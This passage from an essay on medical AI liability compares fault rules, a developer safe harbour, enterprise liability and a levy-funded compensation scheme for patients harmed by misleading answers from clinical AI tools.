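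In the first two cases, the doctor could also be liable under the fault rules or the safe harbour if she should have known that the drug was dangerous in kidney disease. The AMA's policy would protect her in both cases if she used the tool as intended. It would make the developer pay for the dropped exclusion, and would hold the hospital responsible for the untested update if the hospital had required doctors to use the tool. It would probably not protect a doctor who ignored a stated limit, since that is hard to call intended use.

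The safe harbour gives developers the best reason to test, but it is hardest on patients harmed by a tested tool. A version of a tool can pass its test and still make several serious errors a month. If the developer is immune from liability for those errors, patients bear the losses from a risk that the regulator accepted on their behalf. Scherer's version of the safe harbour reduces this problem because it still allows negligence claims. A fund to compensate patients injured by validated tools would reduce it more.

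Developers could catch some errors in trial reports, because public trial registries usually list who could take part. A developer could have its system compare the report with the registry and flag any difference. A doctor could do the same for one trial, but she would have to repeat it for every answer. This supports making the developer pay for an injury when the report was wrong, although that may seem unfair because the researchers made the error and the tool repeated it. If the registry was wrong too, neither the developer nor the doctor could have prevented the injury, and only fairness to the patient supports making the developer pay.

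Responsibility for an update depends on who controlled it. A hospital that could have tested the new version and chose not to should bear much of the responsibility. But many of these tools run on the developer's own computers, so the developer can change the model without anyone at the hospital installing it. In that case, the hospital could have refused the update only if the developer gave notice and offered a way to stay on the old version.

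Under the fault rules and the safe harbour, the patient has to find out which of the four failures happened before he knows whom to sue. He needs the developer's records to do that, and he may not know that his doctor used a tool. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that accountability depends partly on how to prove fault inside an opaque model. Enterprise liability largely spares the patient that work, because he can sue the hospital and developer together and leave them to argue about their shares. It works less well when the doctor used a private account, because the enterprise may then not include a hospital.

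The fund places the smallest burden on the patient, although he must still show that a misleading answer contributed to his injury. That can take years, as it has in many causation disputes under the American vaccine scheme. The fund would also exclude a patient whose doctor ignored a correct warning, while covering one with the same brain damage whose doctor never received it. A scheme like New Zealand's, which covers treatment injuries in general, avoids that distinction but costs much more.

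A levy on each question could pay for a fund to compensate injured patients. At its reported volume, OpenEvidence answers roughly 500 million questions a year. If misleading answers seriously injured 100 patients a year at $1 million each, the fund would need $100 million, or 20 cents a question. The company's annualised revenue had only just passed $100 million in early 2026. With ten injuries a year, the levy would be 2 cents. Nobody knows which number is closer because these injuries aren't counted. A flat levy would also charge careful and careless developers the same rate. The fund could charge less for versions that make fewer serious scope errors, but it would need independent test results to set the rates.
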